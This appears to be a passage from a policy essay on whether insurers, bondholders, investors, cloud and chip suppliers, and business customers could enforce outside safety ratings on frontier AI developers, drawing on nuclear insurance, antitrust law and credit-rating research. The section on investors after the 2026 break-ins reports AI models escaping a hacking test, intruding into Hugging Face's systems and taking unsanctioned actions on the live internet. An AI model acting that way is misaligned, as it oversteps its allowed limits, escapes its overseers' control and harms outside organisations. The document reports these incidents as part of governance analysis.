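AIUC is trying to build such a system for AI products. In 2025 it launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. An outside auditor checks the vendor's controls, and testers try to make the agent misbehave. Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that a small vendor needs insurance to win contracts with large companies, and must adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it. All three work or have worked for AIUC, which gains if they are right.

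The certificate is useful to a company that wants to buy a customer-service agent. It is much less useful for judging whether the developer of the underlying model could stop a thief from copying it, or whether the developer is running an unreleased version unsupervised on its own servers.

There is also a dispute about whether insurers make their customers safer. CSIS summarises a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurance had largely failed to do so. Insurers competed on price, asked shallow questions about security, and paid ransoms that may have encouraged more attacks.

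In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) argues that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and insist on controls such as multi-factor authentication. He argues that insurance helps most when customers had too little reason to be careful before they were insured. He thinks frontier developers fit this description because they are racing each other and could not pay for the damage from a large enough catastrophe.

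Trout also concedes that an insurer can get a better return from spending on lawyers than on safety. After some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by the insurer kept investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduces what the insurer pays but leaves the company as vulnerable as before.

An insurer would buy an estimate of the claims it will have to pay under a particular policy. If the policy covers copyright suits but excludes model theft, the estimate will reflect the risk of suits and not of theft. A developer could then get a low premium by properly licensing its training data, even if its servers were badly guarded.

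### Making insurance compulsory

At today's coverage limits, even a perfectly informed insurer has little reason to inspect a frontier developer. In the Larkfield example, a $50 million policy carries an expected loss of $50,000 a year from the accident, which would barely pay for a week of a good inspector's time. If the law required $10 billion of cover, the expected loss would be $10 million a year, and a team of inspectors costing $3 million a year would pay for itself if it cut the risk by a third.

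The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for mandatory liability insurance for AI developers, modelled on the rules for nuclear power. Trout would first let developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which would charge each developer according to its risk. If developers refused to form one, the government could require them to have insurance and make insurers provide it through a shared pool.

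Compulsory insurance can be a powerful way to control market access. In 2012 the United States and European governments cut off tankers carrying Iranian oil from liability insurance. According to CSIS, nearly all major oil terminals require such insurance before a ship may dock, and Iran's exports plummeted. The cut-off worked because governments acted together and a tanker without cover had almost nowhere to unload. An AI developer without insurance, however, can still rent chips and sell its models.

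Insurers may not have enough money to back very large policies. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic's prospectus calls the market for AI cover "nascent and evolving" and warns that after a catastrophe any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may not have enough capacity. This is partly because a fault in a popular model could hit thousands of policyholders at once. CSIS proposes that the government prepare to cover the highest layer of losses. This would make larger policies possible, but private insurers would still have no stake in harm above their own layer.

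### What nuclear insurers do with safety scores

The nuclear industry has the closest thing to a working safety rating with financial consequences. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams inspect each plant about every two years and score it from 1 (best) to 5. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by the operators, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the scores when it sets premiums.

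INPO doesn't publish the scores. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of the institute, describes its president reading them out, company by company, to the industry's assembled chief executives. Embarrassment in front of their peers may have motivated the executives as much as the premiums did.

The operators also have a financial stake in each other's conduct. Under American law, if an accident at one plant causes more damage than its liability insurance covers, every operator must contribute up to roughly $160 million for each reactor it owns. An operator with two reactors could owe over $300 million for an accident at another company's plant, so it has reason to want the other plants inspected.

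Trout writes that critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants fell by more than a factor of ten over this period, in no small part because of insurers. He adds that by the 1970s insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be far more accurate than a government report's estimate of one in 20,000.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from scores and premiums, because operators also learned from Three Mile Island and worked under a regulator that could close a plant. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

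Nuclear power also differs from AI in that a meltdown that threatens the neighbours ruins the owner's reactor, which is worth billions. The one at Three Mile Island destroyed a unit that had been in commercial service for three months. The owner therefore loses a lot whatever the courts decide about the neighbours' claims. The mutual that uses INPO's scores covers the owner's side of this, paying for damage to the plant and the cost of outages. If someone steals an AI model and uses it to attack hospitals, the developer still has the model and can go on selling it.

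### A bond that pays out after an AI catastrophe

Some people want investors to cover AI risks that insurers won't. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, modelled on those that cover hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer sets up a separate company to hold investors' money in safe assets, and pays the investors a yearly coupon. If a defined catastrophe happens, the investors lose some or all of their money, which goes towards the damage. Otherwise they get it back when the bond matures.

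The coupon would be a base rate plus a surcharge that followed a Catastrophic Risk Index. This index, an independent assessment of each developer's safety, would in effect be a safety rating. Developers would have to disclose risk measures and accept outside audits, because investors wouldn't buy the bonds otherwise.

The proposal's sums start from an expected loss of 2% of the invested money each year. Investors in catastrophe bonds demand more than the expected loss, especially for unfamiliar risks, so the authors add between four and six times that amount:

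coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

They suppose that five large developers would each pay about $10 million a year in premiums, or $50 million in total. If premiums are 10% to 14% of the amount insured, this would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. They think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, with help from regulation.

The full $500 million would pay for only 0.5% of a $100 billion accident. Lower premiums would also be a small incentive. For $100 million of cover, a premium of 14% would cost a developer $4 million a year more than a premium of 10%, and Anthropic took in about that much revenue every half hour in the third quarter of 2026.

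The riskiest developer would not have to take part unless the law required it. A company that expected a bad score could choose not to issue a bond, and the index would then grade mainly careful companies. According to the proposal, regulators could solve this problem by making cover a condition of a licence, but the scheme would then depend more on regulators than on markets.

The event that triggers payment is also hard to define. A court award is accurate but may take years. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining unauthorised control of a set amount of resources, allows faster payment, but a catastrophe might happen without triggering it. Payment based on industry-wide losses avoids arguments over blame, but a careful developer's bond could then pay for a careless rival's accident. The authors acknowledge all three difficulties and suggest combining the methods.

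They also acknowledge that a disaster would probably lower the price of AI shares, so bondholders would lose money just when markets fell. Investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks, but one with a large enough bet could make a net profit from a catastrophe and would then have no reason to press for safety.

According to the paper, if nobody bought the bonds, that would suggest the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might also mean that buyers disliked the trigger or didn't trust the index. If the bonds did sell, they would put a public price on the risk of AI catastrophe, which would be useful even if the surcharge changed nobody's behaviour.

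### Whether refusing money changes what companies do

Campaigns against coal, tobacco and weapons have tried to change companies by denying them capital. How well this works depends on whether a bank refuses a loan it would otherwise have made or a shareholder sells to somebody else.

Selling shares takes no money from the company, which received its money when it first issued them. A boycott can still push the share price down, so that the next issue raises less. The effect depends on how willing other investors are to buy what the boycotters sell. In a simple model where investors weigh return against risk, the boycott raises the yearly return that the company must offer by:

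Δr = γ · w · σ² · (1 − ρ²) · s / (1 − s)

Here s is the fraction of all investors' wealth held by those who join the boycott, w is the company's share of the market, σ is the volatility of its shares, ρ is their correlation with the rest of the market, and γ is investors' dislike of risk. If ρ is close to 1, other shares are near-perfect substitutes and the boycott has almost no effect.

In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimate that existing boycotts of shares in American companies with poor environmental and social records raise those companies' cost of capital by less than one basis point. To raise it by one percentage point, the boycotters would need to hold more than 80% of investable wealth. Berk and van Binsbergen advise investors who want change to buy shares and vote.

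A boycott might raise an AI developer's cost of capital more than that of Berk and van Binsbergen's average company, because the developer's shares are volatile and have fewer close substitutes. To illustrate with invented inputs, suppose a company makes up 2% of the market, γ is 3, and investors with a fifth of all investors' wealth join the boycott. With a volatility of 25% and a correlation of 0.9, the company's cost of capital rises by about 0.02 percentage points. With a volatility of 60% and a correlation of 0.6, it rises by about 0.35 points. Even the larger increase would matter little to a company that expects to grow as fast as Anthropic does. Shareholders who followed Berk and van Binsbergen's advice to vote could be outvoted by the founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes.

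Banks seem to have more influence. *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, by Daniel Green and Boris Vallee, compares coal companies whose longtime banks adopted strict policies to stop financing coal with those whose banks had weak policies or none. The companies whose banks left borrowed less, did not fully replace the lost money, and were more likely to close coal facilities.

This is the best evidence that premise 5 can hold, meaning that a company will change its conduct instead of switching suppliers. But it comes from coal, a shrinking industry with few eager new lenders, whereas Google and Nvidia have been competing to invest in AI. Coal companies also depend more on debt than Anthropic has so far.

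The wording of a bank's policy matters as well. In December 2008 Bank of America said it would phase out loans to companies that mined coal mainly by mountaintop removal, in which miners blast away a summit to reach the coal beneath. A large company that mined most of its coal by other methods could continue the practice and keep its loans. A safety clause that covered only a developer's released models would likewise miss dangerous models kept for internal use.

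Higher financing costs can even make a company's conduct worse. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2023), Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue find that polluting companies tended to become dirtier when their financing costs rose. A company under financial pressure has reason to get more out of its existing plants and delay investment in cleaner ones. An AI developer short of cash might likewise cut research that would take years to earn money, including some safety research, before it cuts products it can sell soon.

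### Investors after the break-ins of 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 were a rough test of whether investors punish unsafe conduct. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an intruder had moved through its systems for most of four days. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the intruder was one of its models, which had escaped from a test of its hacking skills. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs, according to CSIS. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations.

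OpenAI's valuation still rose. In March it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. By 6 November it had received another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, almost 47% higher, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Coatue Management and T. Rowe Price were among the investors.

OpenAI had more trouble raising the money than its valuation suggests. It first sought up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). It then cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion, which Nairametrics links to doubts about whether spending on AI infrastructure is sustainable. Pritchard (2026) reports in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* that OpenAI had extended the round by 2 December.

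OpenAI's finances are enough to explain investors' hesitation. It had about $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. The break-ins may have added to investors' doubts, but the reported reasons don't separate their effect from that of the losses.

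Anthropic had less trouble raising money, and its $81.3 billion flotation on 19 November was the largest on record. It sold 19% more shares than planned and priced them above its original range of $70 to $78, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. Bloomberg Law noted that investors had reportedly ordered six times as many shares as were available. The company received about $79.4 billion before fees, and selling shareholders received the rest, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026).

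The separate $26 billion from seven technology companies is weaker evidence of confidence. Google and Nvidia supplied $10 billion each, and the shares generally carry no votes. Google's purchase and the $2.5 billion from the chipmaker AMD counted towards earlier commitments, so neither was a new decision made after the break-ins. Several of the buyers also stood to sell Anthropic more chips and cloud services.

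Investors did lower their estimates of Anthropic's value before the flotation. In early October, two months after the break-ins became public, prospective buyers still valued the company at up to $2 trillion. They cut this to about $1.4 or $1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, and to $1.2 or $1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 share index fell 6.4% on 5 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

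So investors did not withdraw from either company on a scale visible to outsiders. That counts against the idea that disclosing a dangerous incident is enough by itself to cut a frontier developer off from capital. It doesn't show that investors ignored safety, because both companies' revenue grew quickly over the same months, and their shares might have sold for more without the break-ins. There is no similar company without incidents to compare them with.

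The incidents also cost investors little. OpenAI's model touched no customer data at Hugging Face, and according to CSIS, none of the summer's escapes did substantial damage in the outside world. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of compute for community defences. OpenAI did not agree, though the full amount would have cost it less than one day's revenue.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company would delay its flotation until 2027, citing safety concerns, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). OpenAI, not its investors, made the decision, and a company with quarterly losses of over $10 billion may have had other reasons to wait.

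The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts who spoke to the Associated Press thought the two companies' warnings could appeal to investors before the companies go public. If so, a careful developer might seek an outside safety rating to prove that its caution was real, even before any financier asked for one.

No investor in either fundraising is publicly known to have demanded such a grade. Due diligence, the questions investors ask before they buy, rarely becomes public, so some may have asked detailed questions about security or commissioned their own tests. Those who spoke to reporters mostly talked about costs and growth. Armina Rosenberg of Minotaur Capital, who was waiting for an allocation of Anthropic shares, said the company's public accounts would help show whether the economics of AI were sustainable.

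A better test would be an incident that cost one developer several billion dollars. Researchers could then compare what lenders and insurers charged that company and its rivals before and after the incident, and see whether anyone began to ask for a rating.

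## Cloud providers, chip suppliers and business partners as enforcers

A cloud provider can cut off a developer's compute by switching off the machines or locking its account. By comparison, a shareholder who dislikes how the developer works can sell, and a bank can charge more for the next loan. Few companies can supply compute on the scale that a frontier developer needs, and they measure each customer's use for billing.

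*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early version of the idea. It compares cloud providers with banks, which must check who their customers are and stop suspicious payments. Providers could similarly guard the models on their servers, keep records of use, verify what customers report, and cut off those who break the rules. The paper deals mostly with government rules, but notes that providers could also add safety conditions to their own terms of service.

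The paper built on President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report very large training runs and told officials to make cloud providers report foreign customers who did such runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An American provider that wants to enforce a safety standard now has to rely mainly on its own contracts.

### What a provider can see and stop

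A provider can estimate the size of a training run from its own records:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

Suppose Larkfield runs 40,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip averages 40% of its peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. The run takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the 10^26 at which Biden's order required a report. If Larkfield splits the work evenly between two providers, each sees about 6 × 10^25. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to report in a standard form, so that somebody can add up the totals.

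They also thought that providers could probably tell a large training run from serving customers. This may have become harder, because developers now do much of their training by having a model produce many answers and rewarding the good ones. From outside, producing those answers can look a lot like serving customers.

A cloud provider knows how much computing Larkfield does but very little about how safely Larkfield does it. The provider can't tell whether Larkfield tested a model for dangerous abilities, or what data went into it, without looking at Larkfield's code and data. The law-review article *Compute Monitoring* points out that providers encrypt customers' work and promise to keep it confidential. An outside rater with access to Larkfield's records could provide the missing safety information, as premise 3 requires.

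Withdrawing compute is also imprecise. Heim and colleagues rated cutting off a whole account as highly feasible, but cutting off one model as impossible in 2024 without access to the customer's code or data. To stop Larkfield's new model, a provider might have to stop the old one too, which would cut off every hospital that uses it. The provider could instead give Larkfield fewer chips, but Larkfield would then choose which work to drop.

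### Safety terms for a compute contract

A compute provider could require a developer to earn a minimum safety grade before receiving new capacity. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, so a developer that agreed to this condition with a similar lead time would have a year or more to earn the grade. If the developer failed, the provider would have spent that time building a data centre that now had no tenant, so it would want a deposit or the right to rent the space to someone else immediately.

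The required grade could rise with the size of the training run, for example C for anything up to 10^25 operations and B for anything larger. Larkfield could then continue small experiments while it improved its grade. However, training methods keep getting more efficient, so a run under the limit in two years may produce a more capable model than one over the limit today.

Suspension after a downgrade would put the most pressure on a developer, but much depends on whether the developer has to keep paying in the meantime. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average about $1.4 billion a month. If Google could suspend the service and still collect, a single month would cost Anthropic more than 180 times the $7.5 million a year that a 5-basis-point surcharge would add to its bank loan. But Google might then welcome a downgrade, because it would be paid for chips that it could use for its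 own models. If the payments stopped, Google would lose the $1.4 billion a month and might prefer to overlook a downgrade. The contract could avoid both problems by having Anthropic pay into an account that neither company could draw on until the grade recovered.

The developer would also need time to fix problems. Google's standard cloud terms give a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable-use policy before Google may suspend the service. That is long enough to take down a malicious website, but Larkfield would need months to extend its monitoring to all internal use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors. A compute contract could allow 30 days to correct such errors and six months for repairs, with no large training runs until the repairs were done.

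### What the contracts contain now

Standard cloud terms ban activities such as spreading malware and attacking other networks. Some also restrict whole types of work. Since December 2022, for example, Microsoft has required customers to get its written approval before mining cryptocurrency on Azure. The standard terms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft don't appear to require customers that train frontier models to get an outside safety assessment.

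Cloud providers sometimes enforce their terms of service. Amazon suspended the social network Parler in January 2021 over posts that encouraged violence, and Parler was back online with another host about five weeks later. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military intelligence unit, after the Guardian reported that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

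In both cases journalists or the public could see the misconduct, and the customer was small compared with the provider. Neither is true of a frontier developer with a weak internal safety team.

The large negotiated contracts are hard for suppliers to leave. About 80% of the $518 billion that Anthropic planned to spend with six partners was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA. Neither side can cancel the leases on Broadcom equipment, worth about $161.2 billion, unless the other defaults. The reported terms don't include an outside safety rating, although the full contracts may contain unreported clauses.

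A supplier that wanted to add a safety clause to an existing contract would need Anthropic's consent, which it might get when the two next renegotiate. Such renegotiations happen often. For example, Google's minimum rose by about $10 billion between the confidential prospectus that Reuters saw in September and the amended version in November.

SpaceX has come closest to claiming a right to enforce safety. When it leased its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic in May 2026, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that SpaceX would supply AI companies that were "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity". He said it reserved the right to take the compute back if their AI harmed humanity (Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that the press release did not mention this right and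 that the contract may not include it.

SpaceX may not need it, because either side can use the 90-day exit clause in the agreements, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Willison presumes that Musk himself would decide what counts as harming humanity, and calls this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. With an outside rating, Anthropic would at least know in advance what standard it had to meet.

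Large AI contracts can depend on an outside assessment. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would check any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Some of Microsoft's rights depended on the panel's finding. The panel was to assess the systems' capabilities, not their safety, but a safety clause could work in much the same way.

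### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

Anthropic's main suppliers would lose a lot by cutting it off. In 2025, 47% of its sales went through the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The platforms kept about 16 cents of each dollar.

Broadcom could owe about $43 billion on the larger chip deal if Anthropic stopped paying its rent, UA.News reports. An analyst at KBRA said these chips would be harder than Nvidia's to rent to someone else because fewer customers can use them. SpaceX got 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

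Three of these four suppliers also compete with Anthropic:

| Supplier | What it could lose by cutting Anthropic off | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Payments under a $110 billion contract, part of its investment, fees on Claude sales | Compute and customers for its own models |
| Google | Payments under a $121.3 billion contract, part of its investment, fees on Claude sales | Compute and customers for Gemini |
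| Broadcom | Up to about $43 billion on one guarantee | Very little |
| SpaceX | About a third of its revenue | Compute for Grok |

A supplier might therefore ignore a real safety problem to protect its revenue, or invent one to hurt a competitor. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* notes that the lease's short term lets SpaceX take the chips back if it needs them to train Grok. If SpaceX did so soon after a safety incident at Anthropic, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the reason was safety or Grok.

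A published grade from an independent rater would make a false excuse harder to defend. It would do less to stop a supplier from ignoring problems, unless the contract made suspension automatic. Even then, the supplier and the developer could agree to waive the clause, as banks often do.

### Whether a refused developer could go elsewhere

The premise that developers need outside compute is true of Anthropic, which says demand for its models has consistently exceeded the compute it had available. It isn't true of Google, which designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres. Meta and SpaceX also own much of the compute they use. If cloud providers enforced a rating, it would bind developers that rent compute but not those that own it, some of which also rent compute to other developers.

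Anthropic is also trying to rent less computing power from cloud providers. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and puts them in data centres that other companies run for it. It still depends on suppliers, but no single company controls both the chips and the data centre.

Premise 5 holds better in the short run than in the long run. A developer that lost a large data centre tomorrow could not easily replace it, because compute is scarce. Given a year or more, it probably could. Anthropic already uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and it has agreed to spend up to $86 billion with two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, according to thezvi. Developers could also move abroad, which is why Heim and colleagues think oversight through cloud providers would need many countries to take part.

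Anthropic's response to suppliers holding back has had one rough test. In October 2026, dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* relayed reports that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft because they increasingly saw it as a competitor. Anthropic was leasing its own data centres and turning to other operators. It therefore changed suppliers, which premise 5 says it should not do. But the cloud providers had not offered it more compute in return for better conduct, and it could hardly stop competing with them. A supplier that asked only for a better safety grade might get a different response.

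### Oracle and OpenAI

Sometimes a supplier depends on the developer more than the developer depends on it. OpenAI agreed to a five-year, $300 billion partnership with Oracle, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). S&P estimates that OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion in contracted future revenue, 鲍 reports in *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级*.

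Oracle borrowed heavily to build the data centres, and it has $168 billion of debt and another $260 billion of data-centre lease obligations that are not on its balance sheet. It spends more cash than it brings in. In the summer of 2026 S&P cut its credit rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade.

Oracle would have to put its own credit rating at risk to enforce a safety rating against OpenAI. If its contract allowed it to suspend OpenAI when OpenAI's safety rating fell to D, a four-month suspension would cost Oracle $20 billion in revenue, at the contract's average of $5 billion a month. That is about as much as Oracle's operating profit for the year to May 2026, and Oracle would still have to pay its lenders and landlords. S&P might well cut its credit rating to junk as a result.

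Oracle's position would be stronger if it could quickly rent the machines to someone else. That may be possible while compute is scarce, especially if a rival such as Anthropic can use the same chips. If demand for AI slowed, Oracle would have few other customers for them, and OpenAI could probably get the clause waived. A safety clause in this contract would therefore be least reliable in a downturn, when a developer short of cash might be most tempted to cut safety work.

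### When suppliers refuse together

If one cloud provider refuses Larkfield, Larkfield can go to another. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft all refuse, Larkfield has a serious problem, and the three providers risk an antitrust case. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer is a classic example.

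The Supreme Court considered a very similar arrangement in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). The American Gas Association tested gas burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant Burners, whose burner twice failed to get the seal, claimed that gas utilities refused to supply gas to anyone who used it. The company also claimed that the tests were not objective and that its competitors influenced them. Lower courts threw the case out, but the Supreme Court ruled that the complaint described an illegal boycott and let the case proceed. Larkfield could bring much the same complaint about a safety rating that determines access to compute, particularly as several cloud providers make competing models.

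Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule against members competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that it could not defend the rule by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. Under a more lenient 1985 ruling, courts weigh the benefits of a joint refusal to deal unless the group has market power or controls something that rivals need in order to compete. The three largest cloud providers together probably meet at least one of those conditions.

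Antitrust risk can deter companies from acting together. The insurer Munich Re cited it when leaving a climate alliance of insurers in March 2023, and several other members soon left too. Heim and colleagues expected their proposals to have only a limited effect on competition, but they were considering providers that enforced public rules, and they left a detailed analysis to others.

American law has long let a company choose its customers, provided it acts alone and isn't trying to create or protect a monopoly. Amazon could refuse a developer because of its published D rating, and Microsoft could do the same the next day. They would risk antitrust liability if they had discussed it beforehand, or if each had agreed to refuse on condition that the others did. Parler claimed that Amazon had conspired with Twitter to shut it down, but in January 2021 a judge declined to order Amazon to restore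 Parler's hosting, partly because Parler had almost no evidence of a conspiracy.

When suppliers decide independently, each fears that a rival will take the business it turns away. Lenders have the same problem. Sixteen banks can set the terms of a joint loan, but they cannot agree on how to treat every unrated developer without legal risk. A law requiring all of them to check a rating would solve the problem, because obeying a law is not a private agreement with competitors. Suppliers may also lobby for such a law together, since the US Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961. European law has a similar ban on agreements between competitors, but exempts some that pass enough of their benefits to consumers.

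### What business customers already ask for

Large customers can put a lot of pressure on a developer. Two of them accounted for about a fifth of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026, dpa-AFX reports, or roughly $3.3 billion. If either asked for a safety rating, that would give Anthropic far more reason to get one than a bank's surcharge would.

Business customers have already made one kind of outside review routine. Many large companies won't buy cloud software until the vendor shows them a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the vendor's security controls. The vendor can choose to have the report cover other areas too, such as privacy and availability. No general law requires these reports, but vendors pay for them because they lose sales without them. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given day, while a Type 2 report also tests whether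 they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

SOC 2 shows that customers can make an outside assessment common without agreeing among themselves to require it. It is less clear whether the reports make vendors safer. The vendor hires the accountant and chooses which systems to include, so Larkfield could leave out its internal model. There seems to be little published evidence on whether vendors with SOC 2 reports suffer fewer breaches than similar vendors without them.

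Certification has sometimes failed badly in the related field of payment-card security. The retailer Target passed an assessment against the card industry's security standard in September 2013. Within three months, thieves had stolen the details of about 40 million cards from its systems.

Cyber-security ratings firms such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard scan a company's systems from the internet, without asking permission, for signs of weak security such as outdated software, badly configured servers and machines that send out spam. Bitsight gives a score from 250 to 900, and SecurityScorecard gives a grade from A to F. With these ratings, customers can monitor thousands of vendors and see changes within days.

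These ratings correlate with the risk of a breach. Bitsight has reported that companies it scored at 400 or below were five times as likely to suffer a publicly disclosed breach as those at 700 or above. SecurityScorecard has reported that companies it graded F were almost fourteen times as likely to suffer a breach as those it graded A. Both companies sell the ratings, so independent research is stronger evidence. *The Relationship between Cybersecurity Ratings and the Risk of Hospital Data Breaches* (Choi and Johnson, 2021) found that American hospitals with low Bitsight ratings had a 14% to 33% chance of a breach in a given year.

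In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Yang Liu and colleagues tested how well externally visible signs could predict an organisation's security incidents. They trained a model on 258 measurements of organisations' networks and more than 1,000 incident reports. The model identified about 90% of the organisations that later had an incident and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others.

Even that accuracy would leave a customer with many false alarms. Suppose a bank has 1,000 vendors and 20 of them will have a breach this year. The model would flag 18 of those 20 and 98 of the 980 that won't have one. Only about one in six flagged vendors would have a breach. The bank could sensibly ask all 116 some hard questions, but dropping them all would be a mistake.

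AI developers would be harder to rate from the outside than companies' cybersecurity is. Testers can query every developer's public models, much as Bitsight scans servers, but they can't see how a company guards an unreleased model or who can overrule its safety staff. Cybersecurity raters can also adjust their scores after checking them against thousands of breaches. Nobody has a comparable record of serious accidents at frontier AI developers, and only a handful of these companies exist to compare.

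## What research on credit ratings shows about unrated firms

A company without a credit rating may be a bad risk, too small to pay for a rating, or rich enough to do without one. Lenders who asked AI developers for safety ratings would face the same mix among unrated developers. Research on credit ratings shows what companies give up by being unrated and which give up the most.

### How much more rated companies borrow

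*Does the Source of Capital Affect Capital Structure?* (Faulkender and Petersen, 2006) found that companies with a debt rating have 35% more debt than otherwise similar companies without one. The working-paper version (Faulkender and Petersen, 2003) estimated 40%, using data on listed American companies outside finance from 1986 to 2000. In a typical year, 19% of those companies had a rating, and the rated companies owed 78% of the debt.

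On average, debt equalled 26.6% of the market value of a rated company's assets and 17.0% of an unrated company's. Some of that gap had other causes, because rated companies were much larger and older and owned more buildings and machinery, which lenders like as security. Faulkender and Petersen therefore adjusted for size, type of assets, profits, growth prospects and risk. Among companies with at least some debt, the adjustment reduced the gap only from 7.3 percentage points to 6.8.

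A company may also seek a rating because it already wants to borrow. Comparing the same company's rated and unrated years only partly addresses this. Debt was 4.6 points higher in the rated years, but the company's desire to borrow may have changed at the same time.

To deal with this, Faulkender and Petersen used instruments. An instrument is something that makes a rating more likely but has no other connection with how much a company wants to borrow. Investment bankers told them that a first bond is easier to sell when investors already know the company or its industry. Large companies can also issue enough bonds to create an active market. The instruments were five signs of this:

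- The company is in the S&P 500 share index.
- Its shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange.
- Many other companies in its industry have ratings.
- It is more than three years old.
- It is big enough to issue a bond that qualifies for a leading bond index.

They then estimated the effect of a rating using only the differences in rating status that these signs predict. The estimated gap was 6.1 to 6.7 points, depending on which signs they used as instruments.

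The instruments aren't perfect. A company that joins the S&P 500 may also get better terms from its bank, and companies in the same industry tend to want similar amounts of debt. Several different methods still find the gap, so companies' own choices probably don't explain all of it.

### When bank loans got ratings

Moody's and S&P began to rate syndicated loans, which several lenders make jointly, in 1995. Before then, no company could get such a rating, even if it wanted one. In *The Real Effects of Debt Certification*, Sufi (2006) followed 3,459 listed American companies from 1990 to 2004 and compared each company before and after its first loan rating.

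The companies that gained most had no credit rating in 1994. When they got a loan rating, their ratio of debt to assets rose by about 11 percentage points, more than a third of its usual level. The ratio did not change for companies that already had a credit rating. Newly rated companies also grew about twice as fast as usual that year and spent more cash on acquisitions. Their growth then slowed, but most of the extra debt remained.

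The increase was largest among companies with junk-rated loans, and the published version, Sufi (2009), reports the same pattern. For these borrowers, a poor rating seems to have been better than none. A safety rating might not work that way. If a bank's contract requires a C or better but has no rule for unrated developers, Larkfield would be better off unrated than with its D.

Sufi also looked at 580 loans to 169 of the previously unrated companies. A company's first rated loan was on average 56% larger than its previous loan and had 4.5 more lenders. More than half of the extra lenders were foreign banks and non-bank investors such as loan funds. The interest margin did not change significantly. The rating therefore worked mainly by bringing in new lenders, which suggests that a safety rating would have more effect as a condition for lending than as a reason to adjust the interest rate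 slightly.

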